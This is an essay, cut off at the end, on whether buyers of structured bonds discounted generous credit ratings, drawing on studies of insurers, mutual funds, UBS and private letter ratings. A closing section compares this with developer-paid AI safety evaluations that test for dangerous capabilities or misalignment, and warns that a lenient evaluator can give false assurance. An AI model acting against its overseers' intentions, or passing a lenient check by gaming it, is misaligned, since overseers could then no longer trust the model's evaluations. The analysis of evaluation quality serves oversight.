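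If the bank also becomes suspicious of ratings over the same period and wants an extra 32 basis points, the two changes cancel out and the yield stays the same. If it wants only an extra 12, the yield falls by 20, and the bank appears to trust ratings more than before even though it trusts them less.

### Did the 2002 rule lower yields?

Stanton and Wallace found that AAA and AA CMBS yields fell relative to corporate yields after 2002, but yields on BBB bonds did not. The capital saving could explain this difference, since the risk weight on BBB bonds stayed at 100 percent.

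The timing fits less well. Their chart of these yields begins in July 2002, six months after the rule took effect. In 1997 and again in March 2000, regulators had proposed using ratings, and banks could apply the lower charges from November 2001. Anyone who saw the change coming had reason to buy before the chart begins, so some of the fall in yields should already have happened by then.

Banks also held only 8.5 percent of outstanding CMBS in 2007, compared with 50.1 percent for insurers and 25.3 percent for mutual funds. Life insurers' capital charge on AAA CMBS was the same before and after 2002, and mutual funds had no such charge, so most holders gained nothing directly from the rule. Banks could still have set the price by paying more than other investors, but then we might expect them to have owned more of the bonds.

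The chart omits bonds rated A, which would offer a useful check. Their weight fell by half, so their yields should have fallen less than AAA yields and more than BBB yields.

Stanton and Wallace also offer evidence from rating changes. Among bonds that started below AA, 20.9 percent of rating changes on CMBS were upgrades to AA or AAA, compared with 11.9 percent on bonds backed by home loans. They treat home-loan bonds as a comparison group whose capital requirements did not change in 2002. But according to the FDIC's *Final Rule to Amend the Regulatory Capital Treatment of Recourse Arrangements* (2001), a letter to bank chief executives, the new approach covered asset- and mortgage-backed securities generally. Home-loan bonds are therefore not a clean comparison.

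The capital saving probably explains some of the fall in AAA CMBS yields, but how much is uncertain. Its effect on home-loan bonds is even less certain, because Stanton and Wallace have no similar yield comparison for them.

#### Why regulators relied on ratings

Some commenters on the draft rule objected that an agency might not rate a bond objectively when the bank selling it paid for the rating. The regulators answered in the Federal Register that investors relied on ratings and that this reliance disciplined the agencies. But the rule gave banks that bought bonds a reason to want a AAA rating whether or not it was accurate. The more buyers wanted ratings for this reason, the less they would discipline the agencies.

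Commenters also warned that an early version encouraged rating shopping, because it let banks use the highest of a bond's ratings. The regulators agreed and required the lowest. But a traded bond needed only one rating, so the change gave arrangers more reason to hide a lower one. If one agency would rate a bond AAA and another would rate it A, publishing only the AAA would give the bond's buyers a 20 percent weight, while publishing both would give them 50 percent.

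### Life insurers that needed income

Insurers had to hold the same capital against an A bond as against a AAA bond. An insurer could therefore earn more income without holding more capital by buying the highest-yielding bonds rated A or higher, and structured bonds often yielded more than corporate bonds with the same rating.

Low interest rates made this attractive. An insurer that has promised its customers 5 percent a year but can now earn only 4.5 percent on new bonds will lose money on those policies for years, even if its accounts don't yet show the loss. *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities* found that life insurers exposed to unrealized losses from low rates in the early 2000s increased their holdings of highly rated structured bonds. Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan interpret this as regulatory arbitrage, meaning that insurers took advantage of capital rules that didn't match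 the bonds' true risk.

An insurer that trusted the ratings might have done the same, because if it was short of income and thought two AAA bonds were equally safe, it would buy the one that paid more. The result is good evidence that insurers under pressure wanted yield, but weaker evidence that they knew they were taking extra risk.

Life insurers had some warning that structured bonds could lose money. ThinkAdvisor's *Rating Agency* (2003), a trade-press article, reported that Moody's thought many life insurers were carrying substantial unrecognized credit losses, and that insurers had already begun to record large losses on CDOs and other structured bonds. They may have learned little about mortgages from these losses, though, because the most common CDOs until the early 2000s held corporate bonds (Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam, *The Rise and Fall of Demand for Securitizations*, 2014).

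Structured bonds probably did less for insurers' income than some accounts suggest. According to *The Waiting Game … Over?*, an article in the magazine The Actuary, the net investment yield of US life insurers rose from 5.48 percent in 2004 to 5.68 percent in 2007 as they bought top-rated structured tranches. But an insurer that moved a fifth of its portfolio from AAA corporate bonds to AAA mortgage bonds paying 15 basis points more would raise its overall yield by only 3 basis points, well short of the 20 basis point rise in those figures. Short-term interest rates also rose sharply between 2004 and 2007, which would have raised the income on any floating-rate bond.

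#### Choosing the riskiest bonds in a class

Better evidence that insurers knowingly took risks comes from corporate bonds. *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) compares the quarterly bond holdings of insurers with those of mutual funds and pension funds. "Reaching for yield" means buying riskier assets for their higher yields, here while staying within a limit based on ratings. An insurer needed 30 cents of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A or higher, regardless of their yield.

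Before the crisis, among investment-grade bonds owned by the three types of investor, insurers held 63 percent of the lowest-yielding quarter and 86 percent of the highest-yielding quarter. Becker and Ivashina sorted the bonds into quarters within capital classes, so a preference among insurers for A bonds over AAA ones could explain part of the difference. But the pattern remained after they controlled for each bond's exact rating, sensitivity to interest rates, size and liquidity.

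The higher yields reflected more risk. Within the class of bonds rated A or higher, the quarter that were cheapest to insure against default had about a 1 percent chance of falling to a lower capital class over the next three months, compared with about 6 percent for the quarter that were most expensive to insure. The bonds that insurance companies favored were also more volatile and more exposed to general market falls, and they didn't earn higher returns.

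Insurers reached for yield more when they had little capital to spare, and among insurers listed on the stock market, those with better corporate governance did it less. If insurers had simply trusted the ratings and thought the extra yield carried no extra risk, their behavior wouldn't obviously vary in this way. The governance result comes from relatively few firms, and it doesn't rule out mistakes, because poorly governed insurers might also have been worse at analyzing bonds. Overall, the evidence points more to knowing risk-taking than to trust in the ratings.

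Becker and Ivashina found less support for the idea that pressure to report good short-term results drove the purchases. Listed insurers should feel that pressure most, but after controlling for capital, they reached for yield no more than privately held insurers did.

If insurers behaved similarly with mortgage bonds, they would have weakened the link between yields and losses. Suppose a safe AAA bond pays 15 basis points and a risky one would have to pay 45 if everyone cared about the difference. Insurers compete for the risky bond and push its yield down to 30. The risky bond still pays more, but the extra yield is 15 basis points instead of 30. A researcher might conclude that buyers had noticed only half the risk, even though the insurers knew about all of it and didn't mind.

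The result may not hold for mortgage bonds. Investors can study a company's published accounts and often the history of its earlier bonds, but an insurer buying a tranche of a new subprime deal had much less information.

### Mutual funds and the memory of 1998

Mutual funds' purchases are better evidence of what investors believed, because the funds had no capital requirement that depended on ratings. Many had promised their own investors to buy only investment-grade bonds, but they could still choose from a wide range of those.

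Chernenko and colleagues studied mutual funds' and insurers' quarterly holdings of CDOs and of mortgage bonds backed by subprime and Alt-A loans from 2003 to 2010. Among funds with the same investment objective, those with inexperienced managers held significantly more of these bonds than those with experienced managers.

Investors move money into funds that have done well, which increases the fees, so a manager might take risks to attract more money. But inexperienced and experienced managers could expect similar inflows from good performance, so this incentive doesn't seem to explain why inexperienced managers would take more risk.

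Chernenko and colleagues also compared pairs of funds with the same manager and objective. One was an ordinary mutual fund, and the other was a variable annuity fund, sold as part of an insurance product. Annuity customers respond less to recent performance, so the manager had less reason to take risks with their money. If managers had bought the risky structured bonds to attract inflows, the ordinary funds should have held more of them, but holdings differed little between the two.

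Personal experience explained the purchases better. Managers who had been running funds in 1998, when Russia's default disrupted credit markets, bought less than others. The effect seemed to come from managers whose own funds had suffered poor returns or heavy withdrawals. Funds in cities where house prices had risen quickly bought more, and there were some signs that experience weakened this link between house prices and purchases.

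These results suggest that managers acted on honest beliefs rather than gambling with investors' money. Those beliefs need not have been about ratings, however. A manager in a booming city may have been optimistic about house prices, and one who had struggled to meet withdrawals in 1998 may have worried that structured bonds would be hard to sell.

There may also be a selection effect, since a manager who lost money in 1998 and was still running a fund in 2003 might have been unusually careful to begin with. Chernenko and colleagues call their tests descriptive and don't claim to have identified causes.

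#### Weak insurers and outside managers

Insurers in the same study behaved differently from mutual funds. Among the 100 largest, which had almost 90 percent of the industry's assets, poorly capitalized insurers, whose shareholders had less to lose, held more of the risky structured bonds. Suppose two insurers each own $100 of bonds, and one has $10 of capital while the other has $2. If the bonds lose $5, the first insurer's shareholders lose $5. The second insurer's shareholders lose only $2, and its policyholders, or the state schemes that protect them, bear the other $3. If the bonds do well, both groups of shareholders keep the profit.

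Insurers that hired outside firms to manage their bonds also held more structured bonds. This is the closest the holdings data come to showing that managers bought these bonds because of how clients judged their performance. An outside manager can win business by reporting a higher yield on a portfolio that meets the client's rating limits. But Chernenko and colleagues suggest that small insurers may have hired outside managers because they lacked the expertise to buy structured bonds themselves. In that case, the insurers may have trusted both their managers and the ratings. The data don't include the contracts that would show how insurers paid their managers.

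Insurers and mutual funds bought more of these bonds during the boom, but their purchases grew more slowly than the market, so other buyers must have taken a growing share.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also bought AAA tranches of subprime deals as investments. They held about 6 percent of outstanding CMBS in 2007, according to Stanton and Wallace.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had reasons to want these bonds that had little to do with the accuracy of the ratings. Because lenders assumed that the government would support them, the two companies could borrow cheaply and make a profit on a bond with a very small spread. For example, if Fannie Mae can borrow 10 basis points more cheaply than a bank, it can accept a spread of 15 basis points where the bank needs 25, even if both have the same doubts about the rating. The companies also had federal targets for financing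 homes for lower-income households, and some subprime bonds counted towards those targets.

A very large buyer can also act on its doubts by telling the arranger which loans it will accept, instead of asking for a higher yield. Adelino, Frame and Gerardi (2017), in *The Effect of Large Investors on Asset Quality*, study whether large investors in subprime bonds influenced the loans behind them. If a buyer insists on better loans and then accepts an ordinary AAA spread, its doubts show up in the quality of the loans rather than in the yield.

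Cheap borrowing and housing targets would have made the bonds attractive to the two companies whether or not they trusted the ratings, so their purchases are weak evidence either way.

### UBS and the tranches it kept

UBS is the best-documented case of a bank that lost heavily on AAA bonds. The evidence comes mainly from the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an official investigation. UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008. The largest source was its "super senior" CDO tranches, which ranked above even the other AAA tranches in the same deal. UBS held $50 billion of them just before the crisis and wrote them down by $21.7 billion, or about 43%.

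These tranches paid so little that outside investors didn't want them. UBS's CDO desk kept them because it could borrow from the rest of the bank on generous terms. If the tranches paid 10 basis points more than this borrowing cost, a $50 billion holding would earn $50 million a year, and the eventual write-down would equal more than 400 years of that profit. The desk needed an enormous position to earn a worthwhile amount, which made sense only if losses were almost impossible.

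Keeping the tranches also helped UBS sell the other parts of its CDOs. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the CDO business worked towards the end of the boom only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super senior tranches. No independent buyer has accepted the yield on a tranche that the arranger keeps. If outside investors wanted 30 basis points and UBS kept the tranche at 10, the lower figure would not reflect the outsiders' doubts.

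#### What UBS believed

The Commission found that UBS didn't understand the size and nature of its exposure until August 2007. The bank's internal reports had been optimistic until the middle of that year, partly because the tranches were rated AAA. UBS added to its holding in the second quarter of 2007, and managers considered asking permission to take more risk. The subprime market had already begun to deteriorate by then, and a bank that knew the rating was wrong would have been unlikely to do this.

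The rating also affected the bank's measures of risk. UBS relied on value at risk, an estimate of how much a position could lose in all but the worst periods. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the bank's value-at-risk measures and stress tests drew on five years of relatively positive growth. AAA tranches had barely moved in that period, so they added almost nothing to measured risk and needed little regulatory capital. The effect was similar to that of the US rule for CMBS, but it came from UBS's own risk model.

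UBS bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on some holdings, then left those holdings out of its reports to senior managers, as if it had removed all the risk. Protection of that size on the whole $50 billion would have covered $1 billion to $2 billion in losses.

UBS's internal auditors pointed out that a AAA CDO tranche could deteriorate suddenly once losses had used up the tranches beneath it, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had followed this up. UBS's research analysts published pessimistic reports on subprime mortgages, but they didn't expect AAA bonds to be affected, so they gave no warning about the tranches that later did the most damage.

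#### Whether pay was the real reason

The Commission found no evidence that managers had consciously taken incalculable risks solely to earn higher bonuses. This finding is narrow, since a manager can believe a bond is safe and also have little reason to check. Lanka Business Online reported that UBS admitted its pay structure gave employees "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term". The CDO desk also paid the same internal funding rate for risky and safe assets. If the bank had charged 20 basis points more to fund the super senior tranches, a profit of 10 basis points would have become a loss of 10 basis points, and the desk would have had no reason to keep them.

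The Commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry, which did not try to establish who was personally responsible. UBS had reason to prefer an explanation based on honest mistakes, and the Commission, which supervised the bank, had missed the danger too. But the purchases in the second quarter of 2007 also fit that explanation. UBS trusted the AAA rating, and its pay and funding arrangements made that trust more dangerous.

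#### The bonds that replaced Japanese government debt

A different part of UBS used ratings to decide what it could hold in the bank's liquidity reserve, a stock of assets the bank expected to be able to sell quickly. Varma (2008) quotes the bank's account in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*. In late 2002 or early 2003, UBS's credit department lowered its internal rating of Japan, so the desk that ran the reserve had to sell many of its Japanese government bonds. It replaced them with US asset-backed bonds, which had to be rated AA or AAA, easy to sell and acceptable to central banks as collateral.

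Varma's title slightly overstates the evidence. The quoted passage shows that the new bonds met the bank's rules, not that anyone had compared subprime mortgages with Japan and found them safer. The desk also had to earn as much as before, and asset-backed bonds paid more than government debt. The reserve included bonds backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans as well as mortgages.

By June 2007, this portfolio was worth about $30 billion. UBS had wrongly assumed that it could sell the bonds within a month at an acceptable price, and it wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves. The bank had trusted the rating as a sign that a bond would be easy to sell, although the agencies define ratings in terms of default and credit losses.

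### Were sophisticated buyers fooled?

Stanton and Wallace argue that CMBS investors were sophisticated and informed, so the low yields need an explanation other than naivety. Nearly all the holders were large institutions, and they accepted lower yields as the protection from subordination shrank, even though the decline was public knowledge. If deals issued in 2005 had kept the subordination levels of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have lost nothing.

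The capital saving gives banks a reason to have done this knowingly. It doesn't explain the behavior of mutual funds, or of insurers whose capital charge on these bonds hadn't changed. Stanton and Wallace mention another explanation, common before 2007, that the agencies had been too strict when CMBS were new and had relaxed their standards after seeing low losses. A professional investor could have read every document and still mistakenly accepted this argument.

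Expertise within a bank also has to reach the people buying the bonds. UBS had auditors who understood how CDO tranches could fail and analysts who followed subprime loans closely, but its CDO desk kept buying. Twelve banks that later received money from the government's 2008 rescue program held more than 90 percent of the CMBS owned by US commercial banks. One of them, Citigroup, had also kept CDO tranches that it apparently thought were safe. The rescues make it hard to assume that a large bank understood what it owned, though they don't prove that these banks misjudged CMBS in particular.

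The mutual fund evidence gives the claim more support. Fund managers who had been through a crisis bought fewer of the risky structured bonds, even though all managers saw the same ratings. Their caution may have had little effect on yields, because more willing buyers would still have set the prices.

Buyers who knew they were taking a risk should also have behaved differently depending on who would bear the losses. The weak insurers fit this prediction, since their policyholders stood to bear much of any large loss. UBS's shareholders had far more to lose, and the bank repeatedly refused requests to take more risk in lending to heavily indebted companies. But it let its super senior holding grow to $50 billion because it didn't consider the holding a risk.

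## Repeating the tests on structured bonds rated after 2008

Bonds sold since the 2008 crisis help to separate two explanations for the small premiums investors demanded during the boom. Before the crisis, a professional investor could honestly have believed that a AAA tranche was as safe as a AAA company, but that was much harder to believe afterwards. If premiums were small because buyers didn't know how generous ratings could be, they should have demanded higher yields on generously rated bonds after the crisis. If capital rules and pay had made buyers indifferent to generous ratings, they should have kept buying these bonds without demanding more.

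Suppose BBB bonds pay a spread of 150 basis points and BB bonds pay 245, and an agency rates a bond BBB when it deserves a BB. A buyer who trusts the rating accepts 150. A buyer who knows the rating is too high and gains nothing from it wants 245. A third buyer also knows this but can hold less capital against the bond because of the BBB rating, and might accept 230. A high yield therefore shows that buyers knew about the risk, but it barely distinguishes the second buyer from the third. To distinguish them, we need to know who bought the bonds and whether their purchases varied with the capital rules.

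The best evidence comes from confidentially rated bonds that US life insurers own. These bonds pay more than others with the same rating, and the insurers with the most to gain from generous ratings have bought the most. Some agencies began rating commercial mortgage bonds generously again within a few years of the crisis, but there is little evidence on whether yields reflected this.

### Commercial mortgage bonds and the return of S&P

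In 2011 S&P suddenly lost much of its business rating commercial mortgage bonds. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) uses this loss to test whether an agency gives more generous ratings when it needs customers.

In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated the debt-service coverage ratio (a property's income divided by its loan payments) for "fusion" deals, which combine large and small loans. The new method tended to require less subordination, but S&P's reports to investors still showed ratios calculated the old way. In July 2011, after investors asked about the method, S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. Issuers of fusion deals then stopped hiring S&P for more than a year. In September 2012 S&P published new criteria, which some investors called lenient. JP Morgan hired it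 for a deal within weeks.

Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches, so differences in loan quality can't explain the results. From January 2008 to July 2011, S&P agreed with the other two on every fusion tranche. The table shows what happened afterwards. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.

| Tranches compared | Change in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's and Fitch |
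|---|---|
| All fusion tranches | 0.09 notches more generous |
| Fusion tranches, leaving out those that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 notches more generous |
| Fusion tranches from issuers with above-median market share | 0.14 notches more generous |
| Fusion tranches from other issuers | No significant change |
| Other commercial mortgage deals | No significant change |

The average effect is small, equivalent to one extra notch on about one tranche in eleven. But it appeared only in the part of the market where S&P had lost its business, and mainly for the issuers who could give it the most work. Arrangers also chose when to hire S&P, so they may have used it only on deals where S&P happened to be more generous. No deal issued from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted when Baghai and Becker wrote, so they couldn't test which agency's ratings were more accurate. According to the published version,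 *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), S&P's easier standards coincided with a partial recovery in the number of deals it rated.

Flynn and Ghent (2018) found in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* that agencies new to structured finance gave even higher ratings than the established agencies, particularly on interest-only tranches, which receive surplus interest but no principal. They also found suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the new ones gained market share.

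The evidence on home-loan bonds is more mixed. *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (Van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022) covers American and European tranches issued from 2017 to 2020. When Moody's gained market share, the newer agency KBRA gave better ratings than Moody's to tranches both had rated, but DBRS, another newer agency, did not. KBRA also tended to be more lenient with large issuers.

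#### Did buyers charge for the easier ratings?

Buyers certainly knew that ratings could be too generous. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reports that investors had warned around 2013 and 2014 that DBRS and Kroll (KBRA) were too generous. Banks avoided Moody's after it demanded more protection for the riskiest tranches. When JP Morgan hired S&P in 2012, it also hired three other agencies, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reports that investors worried about an "arms race" between agencies after S&P returned in 2016 from a one-year ban on rating these deals.

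Investors can complain about a rating without demanding a higher yield, however. Baghai and Becker's 2016 paper compares ratings with each other and doesn't test yields, and the main results from Flynn and Ghent and from van Breemen and colleagues also concern only ratings. We therefore can't say whether a tranche paid a higher yield when its rating came from a lenient agency.

In the earlier $100 million deal, moving $2 million from the BBB class to the AAA class saved the arranger $26,000 a year. If a lenient agency allowed this but buyers of the enlarged AAA class asked for an extra 3.2 basis points, the saving would disappear. Arrangers kept hiring lenient agencies, so they presumably expected to keep at least some of the saving. Since buyers had been complaining in public, this is weak, indirect evidence that they were indifferent to the leniency rather than unaware of it. The evidence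 is weak because the agencies might also have won the work with lower fees or faster service.

One post-crisis study, *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019), did examine yields, but it tested a different sign of quality. It looked at commercial mortgage deals after new rules forced issuers to keep some of the risk. Because every issuer had to keep a substantial amount, the amount no longer signaled much confidence, but issuers could still choose which part of the deal to keep. Spreads were lower when they kept only the first-loss piece. Buyers were still looking beyond the rating, as they had before 2008, when they accepted lower yields on deals with large first-loss tranches.

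### Collateralized loan obligations

A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) is a CDO backed by loans to companies, usually ones that already have a lot of debt. The American CLO market had grown to about $650 billion by 2019. AAA tranches made up 62 percent of an average deal, and mezzanine tranches, rated from AA down to BBB, made up 22 percent.

Cordell, Roberts and Schwert, in *CLO Performance*, found that CLO debt tranches earned higher returns than similarly rated corporate bonds. Most CLO debt pays a floating rate, so they built synthetic floating-rate returns for the corporate bonds to avoid the kind of mismatch that distorts comparisons of mortgage spreads. The equity, which is the bottom slice of the deal, also earned more than its risk justified. They attribute the equity's outperformance to a risk-adjusted gap between the prices of the loans and the debt tranches.

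Even a small gap is worth a lot to the equity holders. Suppose a CLO owns $100 million of loans and sells $90 million of debt tranches at an average spread 20 basis points below what the risk justifies. The holders of the $10 million of equity gain $180,000 a year, or 1.8 percent of their investment. The debt buyers can still earn more than they would on company bonds. Coval and colleagues found the same pattern before the crisis, when spreads on tranches of the company index seemed high compared with similar bonds but too low compared with stock options.

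Cordell, Roberts and Schwert think banks and insurers accept these terms because their capital requirements depend on ratings. Insurers' purchases are the best test of this explanation.

#### Insurers and the middle tranches

Fringuellotti and Santos (2021), in *Insurance Companies and the Growth of Corporate Loans' Securitization*, studied the holdings of 5,685 US insurers from 2003 to 2019. The insurers' CLO holdings grew from $13 billion in 2009 to $125 billion in 2019. Their share of mezzanine tranches rose from 5 to 44 percent, while banks mostly held AAA tranches, for which bank capital requirements were much lower.

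Since AAA and A bonds still carried the same capital charge, Fringuellotti and Santos tested whether insurers bought a larger share of the higher-yielding securities within each capital class, controlling for the year, the insurer, and the security's size and maturity. When the yield was one standard deviation (2.14 percentage points) higher, an insurer bought an extra 0.14 percent of the issue. That is about $0.9 million of a typical $650 million issue, and more than the 0.12 percent that the median insurer held. For CLOs, the effect was 2.38 percentage points larger than for corporate bonds.

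Insurers preferred higher-yielding tranches both before and after the crisis. In 2003–2006, their share of the highest-yielding third of CLO tranches rated A or above was 25 to 40 percentage points larger than their share of the lowest-yielding third. From 2011 onward, the difference was 10 to 35 points. If insurers had bought the riskier tranches before the crisis only because they trusted the ratings, we would expect their behavior to have changed more afterwards.

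Insurers with less capital to spare reached for yield more. Property insurers with heavy losses did so in 2005 and 2017, which were record years for natural disasters. A 2010 rule change let insurers report some CLO tranches in a safer capital class than their ratings implied, and the insurers that stood to benefit sought high yields more after it. This evidence favors indifference. It doesn't prove that the ratings were too generous, because a tranche can deserve its A and still be riskier than a AAA tranche with the same capital charge.

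Yields changed more than purchases did. In a 2022 draft, Fringuellotti and Santos report that CLOs paid about the same as corporate bonds with the same rating, or less, before the crisis, but clearly more in the decade afterwards. Investors may have learned to distrust ratings on structured bonds, or fewer of them may have been willing to hold complicated bonds, which would have raised yields even on tranches that everyone considered safe. Insurers apparently weren't fully compensated for their risk, because the deals they favored contained riskier loans but the equity holders received the extra returns.

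### Private ratings on insurers' bonds

A private letter rating is one that an agency discloses only to the issuer or a small group of investors. US insurance regulators give it the same weight as a public rating when they set capital requirements. Most of these ratings come from smaller agencies, mainly KBRA, DBRS and Egan-Jones. Specialized agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies stayed at about 1,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. Privately rated bonds made up 9.7 percent of the bonds that US life insurers bought in the third quarter of 2025, or nearly $30 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Many are ordinary company debt, but about a quarter are structured or loan-backed securities.

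#### The regulators' own comparison

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, has an office that assesses some bonds itself. It compared its assessments of 109 securities with private ratings they received later. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that in 2023 the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, and about 97 percent of the securities got a better grade.

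These securities may not be typical. An insurer that already has a grade from the regulator has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better one. If private ratings were equally likely to be three notches above the regulator's grade, equal to it or three notches below, they would be unbiased. But if insurers used only the higher ones, the comparison would show a gap of three notches. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 after objections from the industry.

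A much larger study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi avoids this problem by using later losses. The study covers more than $4 trillion of assets, according to The Royal Gazette, and Columbia Business School summarizes it in *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). Insurers later recorded lasting losses on privately rated bonds more often than on publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade, yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. A test based on downgrades would therefore have made the private ratings look better than the public ones.

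#### The extra yield

*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both the ratings and the yields, using the holdings of 772 life insurers from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, which included 284,676 different bonds. When one company had both publicly and privately rated bonds at the same time, the privately rated ones had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower, after controlling for the bonds' features. When a bond switched from a public rating to a private one, its charge also fell.

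Privately rated bonds yielded about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. That is about as large as the gap between BBB and BB bonds, so buyers did not fully trust the private ratings. It is also far more than the few basis points that buyers of AAA bonds charged for warning signs before 2008, though most of the privately rated bonds have grades below AAA.

Hidden default risk doesn't account for all of the 95 basis points. *Market Knows Best* (2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, estimates that privately rated bonds carry extra risk equivalent to three notches, but attributes a substantial part of it to lower liquidity. That estimate is close to the regulators' 2.74 notches, but it includes liquidity, while the regulators compared opinions about credit quality, so neither figure confirms the other. The higher rate of losses in the Columbia study suggests that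 illiquidity isn't the whole explanation.

By the formula from the previous section, if capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, a capital charge that is 1.9 cents lower per dollar is worth about 10 basis points a year, or more if the insurer keeps several times the required capital. An insurer could therefore know exactly how risky the bond was, demand nearly all the yield that the risk justified, and still prefer it to a correctly rated bond. The high yields are good evidence against ignorance but don't count against indifference.

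#### The 2021 change in capital rules

A 2021 rule change gives a better test of indifference. Before it, a life insurer's basic capital charge on a bond was 0.39 percent for every grade from AAA to A−. The NAIC then replaced its six capital classes with twenty, which cut the charge to 0.16 percent for AAA bonds and raised it to 1.02 percent for A− bonds. The rules still treated private and public ratings alike.

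Gschossmann and colleagues calculated how much the new charges would have cost each insurer on the bonds it already owned. Insurers whose cost was one standard deviation higher increased the privately rated share of their portfolios by 0.77 percentage points more, which is about half the average share before the reform. The response was strongest among insurers with little spare capital. There was no sign that insurers facing higher costs had already been increasing their privately rated share, but the data cover only about a year before the new charges took effect.

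The increase in insurers' purchases was concentrated in bonds with private ratings, including some sold on public markets, and did not extend to privately placed bonds with public ratings. Insurers were therefore attracted by the private ratings rather than by the higher yield on illiquid assets. Trust in the smaller agencies does not explain the increase either, because an insurer would have had no reason to trust them more in proportion to its new capital requirement.

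This is the clearest evidence for indifference in any post-crisis market, though it concerns capital rules rather than pay. It also shows how a rule meant to discourage risk can make a generous rating more valuable. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the affected insurers' portfolios looked safer after the reform, but about half the improvement disappeared once they corrected for inflated private ratings.

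In August 2024 the NAIC gave its office the power to challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reports that the NAIC has delayed it.

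## Applying the tests to AI evaluations paid for by developers

AI developers also arrange for outsiders to judge their products. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks, or whether it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Few of the customers, insurers, investors and regulators who read the results can repeat the tests, so they face much the same problem as the buyer of a AAA tranche.

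Nobody appears to have measured whether these readers discount an evaluation because the developer commissioned it. Many people have expressed doubts in public, but that doesn't show whether they acted on those doubts. The same is true of the complaints made after the crisis about lenient rating agencies.

### What could take the place of a yield

When buyers are slightly worried about a bond, its yield can rise by two basis points. But a safety evaluation has no price, so doubt about it has to show up in some other transaction.

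Insurance is the closest substitute. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay a bank $10 million if an AI system causes a serious accident, and the developer's evaluation implies a 0.1 percent chance of one each year. An insurer that believes the evaluation needs $10,000 a year to cover expected claims. One that thinks the true chance is 0.3 percent needs $30,000, and the extra $20,000 is how much it discounts the evaluation. But one faulty model could cause accidents at thousands of companies at once, so AI losses may cluster as losses on senior tranches do, and even an insurer that trusted the evaluation would want more than $10,000.

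The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about exclusions rather than premiums. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. An exclusion for all generative AI applies equally to carefully tested and untested models, so it is evidence that insurers worry about generative AI in general, not that they doubt a particular evaluation. Armilla, which began selling AI cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, does its own assessment of a customer's model before insuring it. That looks more like discounting the developer's evaluation, although an insurer would also want its own test because a developer's evaluation can't cover every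 customer's use of the model.

Customers could ask for compensation if a model behaves worse than its evaluation implied. If the developer puts the chance of a failure at 0.1 percent, a promise to pay $1 million if the failure happens costs the developer $1,000 on average. A customer who thinks the chance is 1 percent values the promise at $10,000, so both sides should want the deal. But in 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, offered the service "as is" and capped liability at about a year's fees, regardless of evaluation results. Large customers can negotiate their own terms but rarely publish them.

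Purchasing rules are a blunter way of acting on doubt because they apply to every supplier. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, even if they could only query the system and observe its answers. Rules can also create demand for evaluations regardless of their quality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A developer can keep such a pledge by using a lenient evaluator, much as a bank got the same capital saving from an inflated AAA rating as from a deserved one.

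Anthropic has filed for a public share offering, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, so it may soon have a share price. That price would be a poor measure of doubt about safety, because the same finding can be bad for safety and good for profits. For example, an evaluator's report that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research should worry people who fear a loss of control, but it might please shareholders.

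A reader who doubts one evaluation can also look for a second. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat drew lessons from the results for business customers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that government institutes in the United States and Britain had tested its o3 model, as had three private evaluators. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers can compare one evaluator's findings on four companies. All these tests needed the developers' cooperation, so they provide little evidence of how much customers wanted them.

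### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Mortgage investors demanded higher yields for most of the warning signs that were easy to see, but not for the hidden ones. In late 2026, readers of AI evaluations had access to a lot of information because developers and evaluators published many of their terms.

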